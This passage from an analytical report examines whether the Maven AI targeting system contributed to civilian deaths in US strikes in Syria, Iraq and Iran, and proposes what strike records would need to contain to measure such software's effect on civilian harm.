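| Barisha, Syria, 2019 | Fairly strong, though from one book | None, since it detected a real vehicle |
| Al-Rawi, Iraq, 2024 | Good for the night's strikes as a group, weak for this one | None |
| Minab, Iran, 2026 | Strong, from officials involved in the inquiry | No public evidence of a false detection, but the target's database entry was out of date |

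In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most surveillance was on the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home from a day's work at an olive press. Shabibi, citing Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

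If this account is right, the software contributed directly to the deaths, because without the detection the commander might never have noticed the vehicle. But the detection was correct, and in an accuracy test it would have counted as a success and even as an improvement on the human observers. If the men were civilians, the error was treating the vehicle as hostile, and there is no sign that Maven classified it that way. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

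The evidence about the Iraqi case is weaker. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a deadly drone attack on a US base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian that night and sent his family a letter of condolence.

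Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of Central Command (the American command for the Middle East), had said Maven helped to identify the night's targets. That is good evidence about the strikes as a group, but it doesn't show that an algorithm found this car. When Airwars and The Independent asked about the case in 2026, a spokesperson said an investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those Moore had described.

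If the records don't mention AI, the first answer means little, because an investigator would find no indication of AI whether or not it was used. Even proof that Maven had found the car would not establish that Maven made the error, because the car may have been a valid target. In that case, the failure was that nobody saw al-Rawi beside it, or that somebody saw him and went ahead with the strike.

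### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The target passed through the Maven Smart System, which staff also use for drone strikes. The missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian authorities have given figures from 155 to more than 175.

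The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. According to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in the Los Angeles Times, commercial satellite images show that the site had separating walls and new entrances by 2017. A 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main target database. That database still listed the site as a Guard facility seven years later.

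Staff loaded that entry into Maven with the other possible targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. The error was in the database before any algorithm processed the entry. Even a perfect ranking program would treat a school as a military building if the database listed it as one. It would have been an algorithmic error if a detector had labelled the school a barracks from a current image, but no public account describes that.

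Former officials quoted by Military Times concluded that "humans — not AI" were to blame. Humans did make the original mistake, but this conclusion leaves out how it went undetected. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

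Both accounts can be true. The software may have worked as designed while staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the entry was sound. Missing a problem because a machine does not report it is one of the two forms of automation bias, and the West Point experiment could not test it. Preparing and assessing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier wars but took minutes with Maven, which left less time in which somebody might have rechecked the entry.

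Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies, which supports the claim that software can protect civilians, though the account did not include how many it missed. A much simpler rule, holding back any site that no one had compared with a recent image, would also have helped. If a hypothetical 300 of the first day's roughly 1,000 targets had failed this rule, checking each for 20 minutes would have taken 100 hours, or one 12-hour shift for about eight people.

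The Pentagon has not published its findings. Officials said in September that the inquiry, which began in March, had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. After the elections, on 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing The Atlantic, reported that the causes were still undisclosed. The account of stale data and over-reliance on Maven therefore comes from anonymous officials rather than a published report.

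A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission saw reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime, though the mission's report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman, quoted in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, responded that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

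### Casualty reviews that do not ask about AI

Official reviews of civilian casualties are mainly meant to establish whether a strike harmed civilians. Airwars has examined hundreds of these American assessments, and none so far had investigated the technology used to choose the target. A reader of the al-Rawi file could therefore learn that the strike killed him, but not how the car became a target.

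Many reports of civilian harm never lead to an admission. After reports that American strikes had killed 10 to 12 civilians near Jamaame, Somalia, in November 2025, US Africa Command confirmed carrying out strikes in the area. It said the information did not meet its standard of proof, which requires that American responsibility be more likely than not. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* notes that the command did not specify whether it had interviewed any witnesses. There was ground fighting at the same time, so the command's doubt may have been genuine. But cases that end without a finding of harm don't help measure whether software made the harm more or less likely.

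Marking the use of AI is technically feasible. According to Airwars, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. If that label stayed on a product from the analyst to the strike order, a reviewer could at least see that AI had contributed.

A label showing only that a strike involved AI is becoming less useful, however. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, states that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If so, there are hardly any strikes without AI for comparison. Researchers would have to know what the software did in each case, because finding a target is very different from suggesting which aircraft should attack it.

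### Fewer people to protect civilians

The Pentagon cut staff who assessed the risks to civilians while it was expanding Maven. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme launched in 2022 to map where civilians were and analyse the risks before an attack. Its specialists watched who went in and out of a building to judge whether it was a headquarters or a school, and considered whether a smaller bomb would be enough. Hegseth, who thought lawyers and restrictive rules had constrained American troops, dismantled most of the programme in 2025.

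| Staff | Before the cuts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | More than 150 | About two dozen |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command's team | 10 | 1 |

The first row comes from Bowman's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026), the second from Turse's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), and the third from the Los Angeles Times. Other counts differ slightly. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) puts Central Command's original team at 16.

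Hegseth had asked the top commanders to choose between a 65% cut, a small central office and abolition. Nine chose the 65% cut, which preserved the most staff, and two refused all three options. Central Command warned that losing its team would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. Such errors can harm civilians and also leave the intended military target intact.

None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the attack, though such reviews had become routine in recent years without being mandatory. Bloomberg's article in the Los Angeles Times leaves open whether a review would have caught the error. The database listed the site as a Guard facility, so a specialist who checked nothing else would have missed the mistake. Watching the gate on a school day would probably have shown children there.

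The cuts also reduced what the Pentagon can learn from past strikes. Turse reports that the Civilian Protection Center scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Its remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department was violating federal law and its own policy on civilian harm, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*.

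Bowman reported that a proposal under discussion in August would partly reverse the cuts by raising the number of specialists to about 70, less than half the original total. Hegseth had not yet approved it. In October Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm, but this did not restore any of the lost posts.

The cuts make it hard to measure Maven's effect in Iran, just as the looser rules did in Somalia. The military relied more on software and less on civilian-protection staff at the same time, so researchers can't tell from a change in deaths per strike which of the two was responsible.

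### What a strike record would need to contain

The United States could measure the effect if it kept the same information about every strike, including those that appear to have gone well.

| Entry in the record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Programs and versions used, with their scores and thresholds | Which algorithm was involved |
| Who or what first found the target | Whether there would have been a strike without the software |
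| Dates of the newest image and of the last check on the site's use | Whether old data caused the error |
| Warnings issued and the staff's response | Whether warnings prevent attacks |
| Rules in force, level of approval and civilian deaths expected | How much of the harm comes from policy |
| Number of reviewers and time each spent | Whether speed displaced checking |
| Civilian deaths and injuries, with the evidence for them | The result |

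The record must also include targets that commanders rejected. If software warns that a building is a clinic and the commander calls off the attack, the benefit won't appear in any list of strikes. Defenders of the software have a particular interest in recording these cases, which would be the best evidence that it protects civilians.

Investigators who look only at strikes that somebody complained about will miss deaths in places without a phone signal or a local reporter. They could instead examine a random sample of strikes, each to the same standard, with interviews where possible. A team that already investigates every complaint would need extra people for this.

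Even with good records, detecting a tool's effect on civilian harm takes a large number of strikes. If civilians were harmed in 20% of strikes and a new tool reduced that to 15%, researchers would need about 900 strikes with the tool and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Somalia had 217 strikes in four years. The Iran campaign had more than enough strikes, but almost all of them used Maven.

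Commanders could still compare individual functions. For example, they could give a new warning to some targeting teams a few months before others, choosing the order by lot. If the rules and staffing stayed the same, a difference between the teams' results would be fairly good evidence of the warning's effect. Withholding a promising safeguard from some teams is hard to justify, but if the military can't install it everywhere at once, some teams will have to wait anyway.

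It is reasonable not to publish such records, because their scores and thresholds could help an enemy avoid detection. Secrecy is a weaker reason not to keep them, since the inspector general and congressional committees can read classified files. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences the choice of targets. It would also require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it. The Red Cross has recommended reviewing attacks afterwards, and retesting or suspending systems whose reliability comes into doubt.

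Engineers could test Palantir's new check by running it on the first day's target list as it stood on 27 February, using only information available then. If the check flagged the school and a few dozen other sites, staff would have had time to examine them all, but if it flagged 600 of the 1,000 targets, staff in a hurry might have clicked past the warning about the school.
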